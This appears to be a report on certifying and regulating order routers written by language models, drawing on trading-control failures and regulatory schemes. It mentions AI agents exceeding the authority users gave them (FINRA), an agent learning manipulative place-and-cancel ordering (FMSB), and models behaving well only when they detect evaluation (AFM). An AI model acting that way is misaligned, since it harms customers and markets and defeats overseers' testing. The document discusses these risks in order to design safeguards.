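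Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to stop the orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. A kill function would have let them stop the orders before diagnosing the software.

### Merrill Lynch: limits too high to work

Merrill Lynch had the active price and size limits that Knight lacked, but the SEC found in a September 2016 order that some were set too high to be effective. Mistaken orders sent through Merrill disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. The SEC fined the firm $12.5 million.

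In one example, Merrill allowed up to 5 million shares per order in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. A single order could therefore equal about 63 days of normal trading and still pass.

The Merrill case is the closest legal precedent for a permissive limit in a generated workflow. Merrill had a maximum order size with a valid value, and every order went through it, so a check that the limit existed would have passed. The limit still let through orders that no reasonable person would have sent on purpose.

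Dividing each stock's limit by its average daily volume would have easily shown that the 5 million limit was too loose, before any accident. An execution-based test would also show this by sending an order just below the limit into a simulated market and measuring the price it gets. This boundary test is a good general way to find loose limits because it measures the worst order a limit allows. In the earlier example pool, one trade would be enough to show that the 50% gate is too loose.

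RTS 6 partly addresses this problem by requiring firms to set price collars that differ between financial instruments and to adjust their market and credit limits for different levels of price and liquidity. A limit suitable for a stock that trades 50 million shares a day may not suit one that trades 79,000.

### Citigroup: a warning the trader could dismiss

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

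According to May 2024 notices from the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the day. The algorithm sold about $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. The regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

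The trader had seen a warning pop-up containing 711 messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest. As with the warning in the Aave trade, the software detected the problem and then let the user continue.

Citigroup had no hard block that would reject the whole basket. Its blocks applied only to parts of the basket, and although they removed more than half of the value, the remaining order was still absurdly large. Blocking $255 billion of an order is a good reason to hold the rest until someone has looked at it. A maximum value for the whole basket would have stopped the entire order without that review.

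A metamorphic test could have found this gap. The tester enters an ordinary basket, multiplies it by 1,000 and checks that the system refuses the larger one. The tester must also click through every warning, because a limit is hard only if it still blocks the order afterward. For a generated workflow, the tester sets every field like "allow_unsafe" to true and every confirmation to yes, then runs the order again.

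The original mistake resembles the confusion over whether 0.5 means 0.5% or 50%, because in both cases a valid number has the wrong unit. If the form had shown the total value next to the number of units, someone might have noticed the error, but a limit on value works even when the person or model misreads the form.

| Case | State of the control | A test that would have found it |
|---|---|---|
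| Knight Capital, 2012 | absent: nothing compared the router's output with its input | send a flagged order through each server and count the shares |
| Merrill Lynch, 2012–2014 | loose: size limits far above normal trading | send an order just below the limit, or divide the limit by daily volume |
| Citigroup, 2022 | overridable: warnings, but no hard block on the whole basket | enter a basket 1,000 times too large and accept every warning |

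### How "reasonably designed" works without a number

Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor RTS 6 specifies a number for the largest order or the widest price collar. The US rule requires "reasonably designed" controls and "appropriate" thresholds, so a broker can hardly comply by picking any number it likes, as Merrill's case showed.

SEC staff describe the choice of threshold as a matter of reasonable business judgment. They expect a broker to look into the customer's business, finances and trading patterns and to write down its decision. The broker should be ready to show why it chose the threshold, how the threshold meaningfully limits possible exposure, and how it checks that the threshold still fits.

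Suppose a customer usually sends orders for about 1,000 shares of a stock that trades 79,000 a day. A limit of 5,000 shares allows an unusually large order but blocks a usual order with an extra zero. The broker can justify that limit with the customer's order history. A limit of 5 million would allow even an order with three extra zeros, so it is hard to see how the broker could answer the second question.

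The standard applies to the design of the control, so one day's results don't settle whether the control meets it. A trade can turn out badly even under a sensible limit, and years without an accident don't prove that a limit works. Similarly, a log may show no rejected orders because every order was reasonable or because the limit is too high to reject anything. Testers can find out which by sending deliberately mistaken orders through the system.

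Under this approach, firms learn whether a limit was acceptable only when a regulator examines it, possibly after a loss has made the answer seem obvious. A fixed number in the rule would be more predictable for firms, but it would have to cover large and tiny stocks, calm and stressed markets, and customers with very different accounts. No single default slippage tolerance suited all trades, which suggests that a fixed number would often be wrong.

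SEC staff guidance also allows a broker to raise a credit threshold after a customer has reached it, if this is appropriate in the circumstances, but the broker must follow its supervisory procedures and record the reasons. A model that raises a 5% limit to 10% after reaching it has not followed any such procedure.

### When a customer's agent sends the order

In the US, a broker with market access is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, whether the order came from a person, a hedge fund's algorithm or an AI agent. The SEC was particularly concerned about brokers that relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. An agent's built-in price-impact gate is an assurance of this kind. It may help the customer, but the broker still needs its own checks.

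The broker also can't transfer this duty to the customer by contract. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a broker to allocate some regulatory checks to a customer only if the customer is itself a registered broker, and the broker providing access remains responsible even then. That broker must keep the financial checks itself. Robinhood's statement that customers are "solely responsible" for their agents may affect whether Robinhood or the customer bears a loss, but it can't remove any duties the market access rule places on a broker.

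Those duties may fall on a firm that doesn't deal directly with the customer. Many brokers send customers' orders through another firm that has access to the exchange. If a broker has no other access, SEC staff say the rule applies only to the firm providing that access. For the credit threshold, that firm's customer is the broker, and the person whose agent placed the order is one of perhaps millions who trade through that broker.

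If the access firm gives the broker a threshold of $500 million, an agent that loses all of a $20,000 account in a morning will never come near it. The access firm still has to reject orders with an erroneous price or size, and it may ask the broker for assurances about limits on individual customers. The broker has other legal duties to its customers and its own reasons to set such limits. But customers can't assume from the legal requirement for pre-trade controls that one of those controls is sized for their account.

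When clients send orders electronically under a firm's trading code, RTS 6 requires the firm to pass every order through its own checks, separate from the client's, and only the firm may set or change the limits. If the client uses third-party trading software, the firm must ensure that the software includes controls equivalent to those in RTS 6. A workflow generator could plausibly count as such software, although RTS 6 was not written with one in mind.

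### Trades with no broker in between

These duties all fall on brokers, investment firms or trading venues. A person who trades from their own wallet on a decentralized exchange may deal with none of the three.

Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers with access to securities trading on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders). Someone who swaps ETH for USDC through a pool does not use a broker's access to either kind of venue. RTS 6 applies to investment firms, not private individuals. The company behind a wallet or swap website might fall under financial regulation, depending on what it does and whether the tokens count as securities, but this is disputed and can differ between countries.

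In conventional markets, the exchange may still reject an order if the broker's checks fail. The FCA Handbook's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to run their own price collars and limits on order value and volume. A constant-product pool has no such limits, as the Aave trade showed.

Stock exchanges can also cancel some trades that were clearly mistakes, but a completed swap on a blockchain is final. A direct trade on a decentralized exchange can therefore lack the broker's check, the venue's check and any chance of reversal. Any remaining protection comes from the workflow, the wallet or the website, and in a generated workflow, a language model may have written the only limit.

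A smart account can enforce a maximum order value much as a broker does, and a broker that traded tokenized shares on a regulated venue would have to apply the usual controls. But someone who trades directly has to choose this protection, while a broker's customer gets it by law.

### Do AI trading risks fit the existing controls?

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, sees no clear need at present for a separate regulatory framework for AI models. Its *AI in Trading* (2026), based on discussions with practitioners at member firms, argues that the risk comes more from the scope and complexity of the task than from the AI technique.

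It mainly argues that the important controls sit outside the model. In one case study, a currency trading firm uses language models to turn news and reports into signals. Other models use the signals to predict prices, and an algorithm decides when and where to trade. Independent software checks each order's price, size and resulting position before it goes out, so an error anywhere in the chain can do only as much damage as those checks allow.

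This argument is convincing for a single costly order. A price collar compares two numbers, whether a person, a formula or a language model produced the order. Knight and Citigroup sent disastrous orders without AI, and the controls that would have stopped them would work just as well on a generated workflow.

As models become harder to interpret, the FMSB also wants firms to put more effort into monitoring models' outputs and less into explaining how the models reached them. This fits the evidence from DeFiFlowBench, where running the trades revealed the unsafe workflows without anyone having to know why the model had left out a gate.

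The argument is weaker where generative AI is used directly for trading. In February 2026, the FMSB understood that nobody was using it this way in wholesale markets, so it did not make generative AI a central focus. Five months later, Robinhood opened accounts for customers' AI agents. This retail service is outside the FMSB's subject, but it shows how quickly a description of current practice can become too narrow.

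The FMSB also says that the situation would be different if AI were part of the control layer. This is the case for a generated workflow with its own gate if nothing else checks the trade. That arrangement is unusual for a bank but common on a decentralized exchange.

The FMSB wants validation to establish, at a minimum, that a model gives the same output under equivalent conditions. A language model may not, but a firm can save the finished workflow and test that fixed version instead. RTS 6 also requires a designated person to authorize each new trading algorithm. If a service generates thousands of workflows a day and each one counts as new, nobody could review them seriously.

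Perhaps the best objection comes from the FMSB's own case study of market-making agents, in which two firms use agents that learn from their own trades and adjust their prices with little human input. The FMSB concedes that this much autonomy would make it difficult to decide how to test such a system and whether its controls are "reasonably designed". An agent might, for example, learn to place and quickly cancel large orders because this helps its other trades. That could amount to market manipulation even if every order were within the price and size limits. The FMSB proposes an independent layer that looks for prohibited patterns, a named person responsible for the code, and another responsible for how the firm uses it.

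Naming an owner makes sense at a bank, where that person can read the code and has the authority to switch it off. It works less well for a customer who typed one sentence into an app and received a workflow they can't read. The customer owns the account, the model wrote the steps, and a software company chose the model and its instructions. Existing rules are clear about the broker's duties, if there is a broker, but they don't specify who should have noticed the 50% gate.

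## How could a regulator certify an order router written by a language model?

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular thing met stated conditions on a particular date. For an order router written by a language model, a regulator first has to decide what the certificate covers. It could cover the model, each workflow the model writes, the guard that checks the orders, or the firm's process for managing all three.

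### The model, the workflow, the guard or the firm

A model's safety depends heavily on how a firm uses it, so certifying the model once for all firms might be efficient but would be unreliable. In DeFiFlowBench, the same small Gemini model produced 19 unsafe trades with a direct prompt and none with a safety instruction. A single certificate for the model would have been badly wrong for one of those setups.

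Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a vendor's submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that coordinates financial regulation), gives a similar example of one model that could draft research summaries, recommend credit decisions to a human underwriter, or execute payments. The possible damage differs greatly across the three jobs, even though the technology is identical.

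The frequent replacement of models is a lesser problem for certification, because rerunning a few thousand simulated trades on a new model mostly takes computing time. A more serious problem is that the test measures only how often a model writes a bad workflow. A model that writes one in 2,000 may pass without the regulator knowing how much money that workflow can lose.

A saved workflow is easier to certify because it doesn't vary. A tester can check its graph, search for costly orders with a solver, and tie the certificate to a fingerprint of the exact file. But if a service writes thousands of workflows a day, only software can check them all, and the regulator then has to decide whether to trust that software.

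The guard is a better candidate for certification. It can be a small program that does arithmetic, it rarely needs to change, and its limits apply to whatever the model writes. If it meets the requirements described earlier, the maximum loss doesn't depend on the model. But the guard covers only what it measures, so it won't detect that the workflow sold the wrong token at a fair price. The certificate also has to include the limits, because a guard with a limit as loose as 50% can still work perfectly as a program.

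A regulator could certify the firm's process, which is the option closest to what RTS 6 already does. The certification would remain valid whenever the model changed, and it would cover matters that software tests cannot settle, such as who may raise a limit. However, a firm can follow a careful process and still approve a badly chosen limit.

A regulator would probably do best to certify the guard together with its limits and its position between the router and the market. The firm would run automatic checks on every workflow and be responsible for any changes. It would also test the model and record the results, but the regulator would not certify the model separately.

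Certavixx Technologies would go further and assess the whole "delegated decision-and-action system", which includes the model, prompts, memory, tools, permissions, data and the points where people make decisions. The company argues that if each department looks after one component, nobody is accountable for what the whole system is authorized to do. That is a good reason to describe the entire system in the certificate's file. But if the certificate depended equally on every part, rewording a prompt would affect it as much as disabling a guard.

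### India registers each algorithm

India already has a compulsory scheme for trading software used by the public. The rules are in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) that TaxGuru (2025) reprints in full. A broker must get the stock exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers, and again before changing it. Every order carries an identifier issued by the exchange. Exchanges must test the algorithms in simulations, monitor their orders and be able to shut off all orders from a single identifier.

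The rules distinguish white-box algorithms, whose logic users can see and reproduce, from black-box algorithms, whose logic they can't. Anyone who provides a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed report on it. If its logic changes, the provider must register it as a new algorithm.

The circular doesn't mention language models. A saved workflow with a readable graph and fixed limits could plausibly count as white-box. A router that calls a language model during each trade looks more like a black box. If the model writes a new workflow for every request, each workflow may well need its own registration.

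Registering each workflow separately would quickly become impractical. Registration takes 10 working days, or 7 for execution algorithms with disclosed logic, according to the broker Angel One. Under the 10-day timetable, a service that wrote 5,000 workflows every working day would always have 50,000 awaiting registration, and a user who wanted to sell immediately would have to wait two weeks for permission.

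The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) enforces part of the scheme when orders arrive, by rejecting any order labelled as non-algorithmic that carries an algorithm's identifier. This catches inconsistent labels, but a correct identifier doesn't prove that the approved version of the software sent the order. NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) explains that algorithms from outside providers must run on the broker's servers, where the broker controls the risk checks and could compare the running software with the approved copy.

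Customers who write their own software run it on their own machines and have to register it only if it sends more than 10 orders a second. Speed is a poor guide to how much money an algorithm can lose. The SEC's hypothetical faulty algorithm from the previous section sent orders worth $6,000 each, so at 10 orders a second it would send $7.2 million worth in two minutes without needing registration. The Aave loss came from a single order. Orders below the threshold still carry a standard tag and go through the broker's risk controls, so preventing large losses depends heavily on how the broker sets those controls.

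NSE also bars algorithms from sending market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. This rule prevents orders with no price limit, but not orders with a loose one. The Aave order, for example, had a minimum payout, but it was worth only about $36,000.

NSE separately requires brokers using algorithmic software to file a report on their AI systems every six months, even if they have none, according to IndiaLaw LLP's *NSE Circular On AI/ML Reporting* (2026). These reports give the exchange an inventory of AI systems but don't test them. In November 2026, Moneycontrol Hindi's *SEBI AI Guidelines* (2026) reported that SEBI would soon publish guidelines on accountability, disclosure of AI use and human oversight of important decisions. Six days later, Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) described the guidelines as still in preparation.

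### European firms certify their own tests

RTS 7, a companion to RTS 6, covers trading venues in the EU. Venues must require their members to certify, before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, that they have tested it to avoid creating or contributing to disorderly trading. Members must also explain how they tested it.

This requirement applies to every member of an EU venue, but each firm certifies its own work. The certificate also covers effects on the market rather than on the customer. A router that sells a customer's shares 9% too cheaply might not disturb anyone else's trading, so a firm could honestly certify it. To protect the customer, the certificate would also need a statement about the largest loss the customer could suffer.

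*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory, non-binding study by the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, considers what else self-learning systems might require. It proposes that every agent able to submit, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. Any agent created by another would inherit that agent's regulatory status. Otherwise, a router could pass a forbidden order to an unregistered agent.

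The AFM also wants firms to show that safeguards still work after a model is deployed and after it is retrained. Firms would keep records of model versions, retraining, changes to the model's objective and interventions by staff. The study discusses AI tools that choose between venues, as order routers do, but it focuses mainly on the risk that software will learn manipulative or exploitative behavior while trading. A workflow that stays fixed after the model has written it avoids much of that risk.

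FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, warns in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or go beyond the authority a user meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider restricting what agents can do, tracking their actions and deciding where a person must be involved. The report creates no new legal duties, but existing ones, such as the SEC's market access rule, still apply.

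### Singapore's checkpoint before each action

On July 3, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial and technology firms published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR. It describes a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution, much like the runtime guard described earlier. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) lists its four components:

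- a check that the agent is registered and is the one it claims to be
- a repository of controls, drawn from regulations, the firm's policies and the user's instructions
- an engine that compares each proposed action with those controls
- a log that shows any later tampering

The engine can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically or "observe" it. In *Taming the Agent*, Majewski (2026) explains that "observe" means the action goes ahead but the firm monitors it more closely.

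Suppose a firm's controls automatically allow trades with quoted losses of up to 3%, send trades with losses between 3% and 5% to a person for approval, and block anything higher. In the example pool of 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC, a sale of 10 ETH loses 1.3% and goes through. A sale of 45 ETH loses 4.6% and waits for approval. The engine blocks a sale of 100 ETH, which would lose 9.3%. The "observe" outcome would not help with a sale like this, because a completed swap on a blockchain is final. A certificate should therefore specify which actions may receive the "observe" outcome.

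Firms can connect agents to SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. The agent can produce a record before each action, or a gateway can intercept the agent's outgoing requests. The gateway is easier to certify because the tester doesn't have to rely on the agent to produce the record. Either way, the tester has to confirm that the router has no other connection to the market.

SAFR's stated scope includes agents that submit trading orders, but the published use cases concern payments, wealth management and client engagement, so they offer little direct evidence about order routing.

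Majewski reads SAFR as a clear sign of where regulation is heading. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither guidance nor a supervisory expectation and doesn't anticipate either, though Majewski may still be right about the direction. MAS has drafted separate guidelines on AI risk that do set out what supervisors expect. The consultation on that draft closed in January 2026, according to Ang and Samynathan (2026) in *Fintech 2026*.

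| Document | What someone checks | Who checks it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's retail algorithm rules | each registered algorithm | the exchange and the broker | binding on all brokers since April 1, 2026 |
| EU RTS 7 | the testing of each algorithm | the firm, which certifies it to the venue | binding |
| Singapore's SAFR | each action before execution | the firm | voluntary |
| MAS draft guidelines | the firm's management of AI risk | the firm and its supervisor | draft at the January 2026 consultation |
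| FINRA's 2026 report | the firm's supervision of agents | the firm | no new duties |
| AFM's 2026 study | safeguards, records and a responsible sponsor | the firm and its supervisor | proposals for debate |

None of these documents sets a maximum loss for a customer's order.

### Giving the regulator a model it can query

Even an accurate written description of a router may not let a regulator work out what the router would do in an unusual case. In the 2010s, Grant Passmore and Denis Ignatovich, founders of the verification company Aesthetic Integration (later Imandra), proposed that firms describe trading venues, routers and similar systems in a precise mathematical language. Regulators could then use software to prove properties of the description or search for counterexamples.

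Such a model treats the system as a set of states and rules. A venue's state includes the orders waiting to trade, and the rules define exactly how each new message changes that state. For a router, the inputs would be the customer's order and the current prices, and the output would be the smaller orders it sends. A regulator could check that the smaller orders never add up to more than the customer's order, a condition that Knight Capital's router violated.

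In their best-known example, Passmore and Ignatovich modelled the published rules for ranking orders at a private trading venue run by the bank UBS. They found that the ranking was not transitive, so order A could rank above B, and B above C, while C ranked above A.

A router can easily have the same fault. Suppose it compares pools in pairs. If two quotes are within 0.5% of each other, it picks the pool with the lower network fee; otherwise it picks the better quote.

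| Pool | Quote (USDC) | Network fee (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 5 |
| B | 10,040 | 10 |
| C | 10,080 | 15 |

A beats B and B beats C on fees, but C beats A because their quotes differ by 0.8%. If the router first compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A, and the user receives 70 USDC less after fees only because the pools were listed in a different order.

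Ordinary tests could easily miss this flaw because each comparison looks reasonable. A solver can find it by searching for three pools that form a cycle. Ranking the pools by quote minus fee removes it.

This approach suits generated workflows because software can translate their typed graphs directly. If the router consults a language model while it trades, the regulator can assume the model might return any answer. A proof under that assumption that the guard keeps losses within the limit remains valid when the firm replaces the language model.

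The mathematical model still has to match the software that runs. None of the schemes in the table requires firms to submit one.

### An example file for one router

The following file illustrates a hypothetical scheme. It covers a router that sells ETH for USDC in pools on Ethereum. A smart account holds the ETH and accepts only transactions the guard has approved.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Responsible firm | a named company and a named manager who can switch the router off |
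| Declared markets | three pools, listed by address, each with its fee and pricing rule |
| Largest order | 100,000 USDC at an independent price |
| Largest quoted loss | 5% of the order's value at the independent price |
| Slippage tolerance | at most 100 basis points |
| Largest loss per order | 5,950 USDC |
| Largest loss in any 24 hours | 10,000 USDC |
| Missing or old price | refuse the order |
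| Versions | fingerprints of the guard and its settings, plus the names of the model and prompt |

The largest loss per order comes from applying the earlier formula, which combines a gate with a slippage tolerance, to the entries above it: 100,000 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.99) = 5,950 USDC. The daily limit covers a moving 24-hour period. If it reset at midnight instead, the router could lose 10,000 USDC just before midnight and another 10,000 just after.

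The file needs evidence that every order goes through the guard. A tester would run the deletion check on a diagram of the whole system, with the guard as the gate. The tester would also try to send an unapproved transaction and confirm that the smart account rejects it. Each day after launch, the firm would match every blockchain transaction with an approval. Knight's failure on one server out of eight is a good reason to compare the guard's fingerprint on every machine.

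The next step is to test each limit with orders on both sides of it. Each order should comfortably meet all the other limits, so that only the limit being tested can cause a refusal.

| Limit | The guard must allow | The guard must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Order value, with ETH at 3,000 USDC | 33.33 ETH (99,990 USDC) | 33.34 ETH (100,020 USDC) |
| Quoted loss, in a pool of 200 ETH and 600,000 USDC | 9.92 ETH (4.998%) | 9.93 ETH (5.002%) |
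| Slippage tolerance | 100 basis points | 101 basis points |
| Loss in 24 hours, with 9,000 USDC already used | an order that could lose 999 USDC | an order that could lose 1,001 USDC |
| Age of the price, with a limit of 15 seconds | 14 seconds | 16 seconds |

If someone mistakenly set the guard to 50%, the sale of 9.93 ETH would reveal the error immediately. The tests also catch a guard that is too strict, which a count of unsafe trades would miss.

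These tests cover the guard but not the rest of the path from a user's request to a completed trade. The model might misread the amount or sell when the user asked it to wait. For errors like these, the firm could claim that fewer than one request in 1,000 leads to a trade that breaks the user's instructions.

By the earlier formula, the firm needs 2,995 independent tests without a failure to support that claim at 95% confidence, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just below 0.05. If it allows one failure, it needs about 4,740 tests.

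The loss limits still matter, because they also apply to the rare mistakes that such tests can miss.

The last part of the file lists events that void the certificate or part of it. Certavixx Technologies recommends reassessment after specified events because a yearly review can come far too late for a model that changes overnight. For this router, the events might be:

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
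| The firm changes the guard, its limits or its price source | the certificate is void until the boundary tests pass again |
| A transaction reaches the market without approval | the certificate is void, and the router stops |
| A loss exceeds a declared maximum | the certificate is void, and the router stops |
| The firm adds a pool | the certificate doesn't cover that pool until the firm has tested it |
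| The firm changes the model or prompt | the claim about user instructions is void until the firm repeats the 2,995 tests |
| 12 months pass | the certificate expires |

The guard's part of the certificate stays in force when the model changes, so a firm could adopt a new model every few months without repeating the whole procedure, as long as the new model can't change the guard.

Certavixx Technologies would also refuse to let strengths elsewhere offset some faults, including unrestricted access to customer funds, a missing audit trail and an untested emergency stop. That rule is sensible for this file, because 2,995 clean tests wouldn't make up for a router being able to bypass its guard.

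### What if liquidity changes after the tests?

The file certifies a maximum loss rather than a safe order size, such as 33 ETH, because a certified size would be out of date as soon as depositors withdrew their tokens. If a pool of 1,000 ETH shrinks by 90% at the same price, the guard reads the new reserves and allows a sale of only about 5 ETH. The maximum loss still holds, but the router is much less useful, so the firm should also publish how often the guard refuses orders.

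Fast price changes are harder to handle because the guard accepts prices up to 15 seconds old. If ETH rises 2% on other markets in that time, a sale at the worst allowed price loses 7.8% of the ETH's current value instead of 5.95%. The file should either state that the maximum loss is measured against the price the guard used, or add an allowance for the delay. A shorter age limit reduces this error but blocks more trades when the price feed is slow.

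### Can firms tune their routers to pass?

A firm can get a faulty router certified by repeating the test until it passes and reporting only the clean run. A router with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake on each request has only a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a mistake. If the firm retries with fresh tests, the router has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The firm should have to register each attempt before it starts and report all of them. An independent tester should choose new requests for each attempt and keep them secret beforehand.

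Tuning is less of a worry for the guard, because a firm that adjusts its software until it gives the right answer on both sides of every limit has mostly built a working guard. The tester can vary the pool sizes and prices to keep the software from memorizing particular amounts.

The AFM notes that language models sometimes comply because they detect that they are being evaluated, so clean test results might overstate how well a model behaves with real users. A guard that only does arithmetic cannot detect a test, which is another reason to base the maximum loss on the guard. To support the claim about user instructions, the firm also has to keep checking samples of real trades.

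### Would customers trust the certificate too much?

Some customers would probably assume that a "certified" router gets good prices or that buying ETH is a sound investment. This file supports neither belief, because it allows a loss of 5,950 USDC on one order and doesn't cover later changes in the price of ETH.

The certificate can state the router's limits in money on the same screen where the user approves the order. "This router can lose up to 5,950 USDC of your 100,000 through a bad price" is much harder to misread than a badge. Customers can also compare the numbers, which may push firms to choose tighter limits. But people dismiss warnings, as they did in the Aave and Citigroup cases, so the regulator should also refuse to certify a router with an absurdly high maximum loss.

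### Who pays for the tests?

A large broker can spread the cost over millions of customers, while a small firm pays for much the same work with far fewer. The work seems to have been a burden in India, where SEBI (2025) extended its deadline after learning that most brokers needed more time to change their systems. From January 5, 2026, brokers that had missed the interim milestones could not take on new retail clients for this kind of trading.

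It is less clear whether the rules favor large brokers. Mint's *Sebi’s algo rules spark race among brokers to build in-house strategies* reports that India's three largest brokers had about 59% of active clients in February 2026, but it attributes their lead to low prices and a boom in derivatives trading, which came before the new rules took full effect. *SEBI’s Gift For Stock Brokers* (Rana, 2026) reports that in October 2026 SEBI's chairman proposed compliance requirements graded by broker.

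Small firms could share a certified guard and test only their own settings and connections to the market. This would avoid much duplicated work, but a fault in the shared guard would affect all of them at once. The regulator would need to know which firms use it and be able to suspend all their certificates together.

Regulators could also match the amount of testing to the possible loss. Running 2,995 tests of how a router follows instructions is hardly necessary if the router can lose at most 500 USDC a day, but it is necessary if the router handles $50 million orders, even if it sends only one a year.
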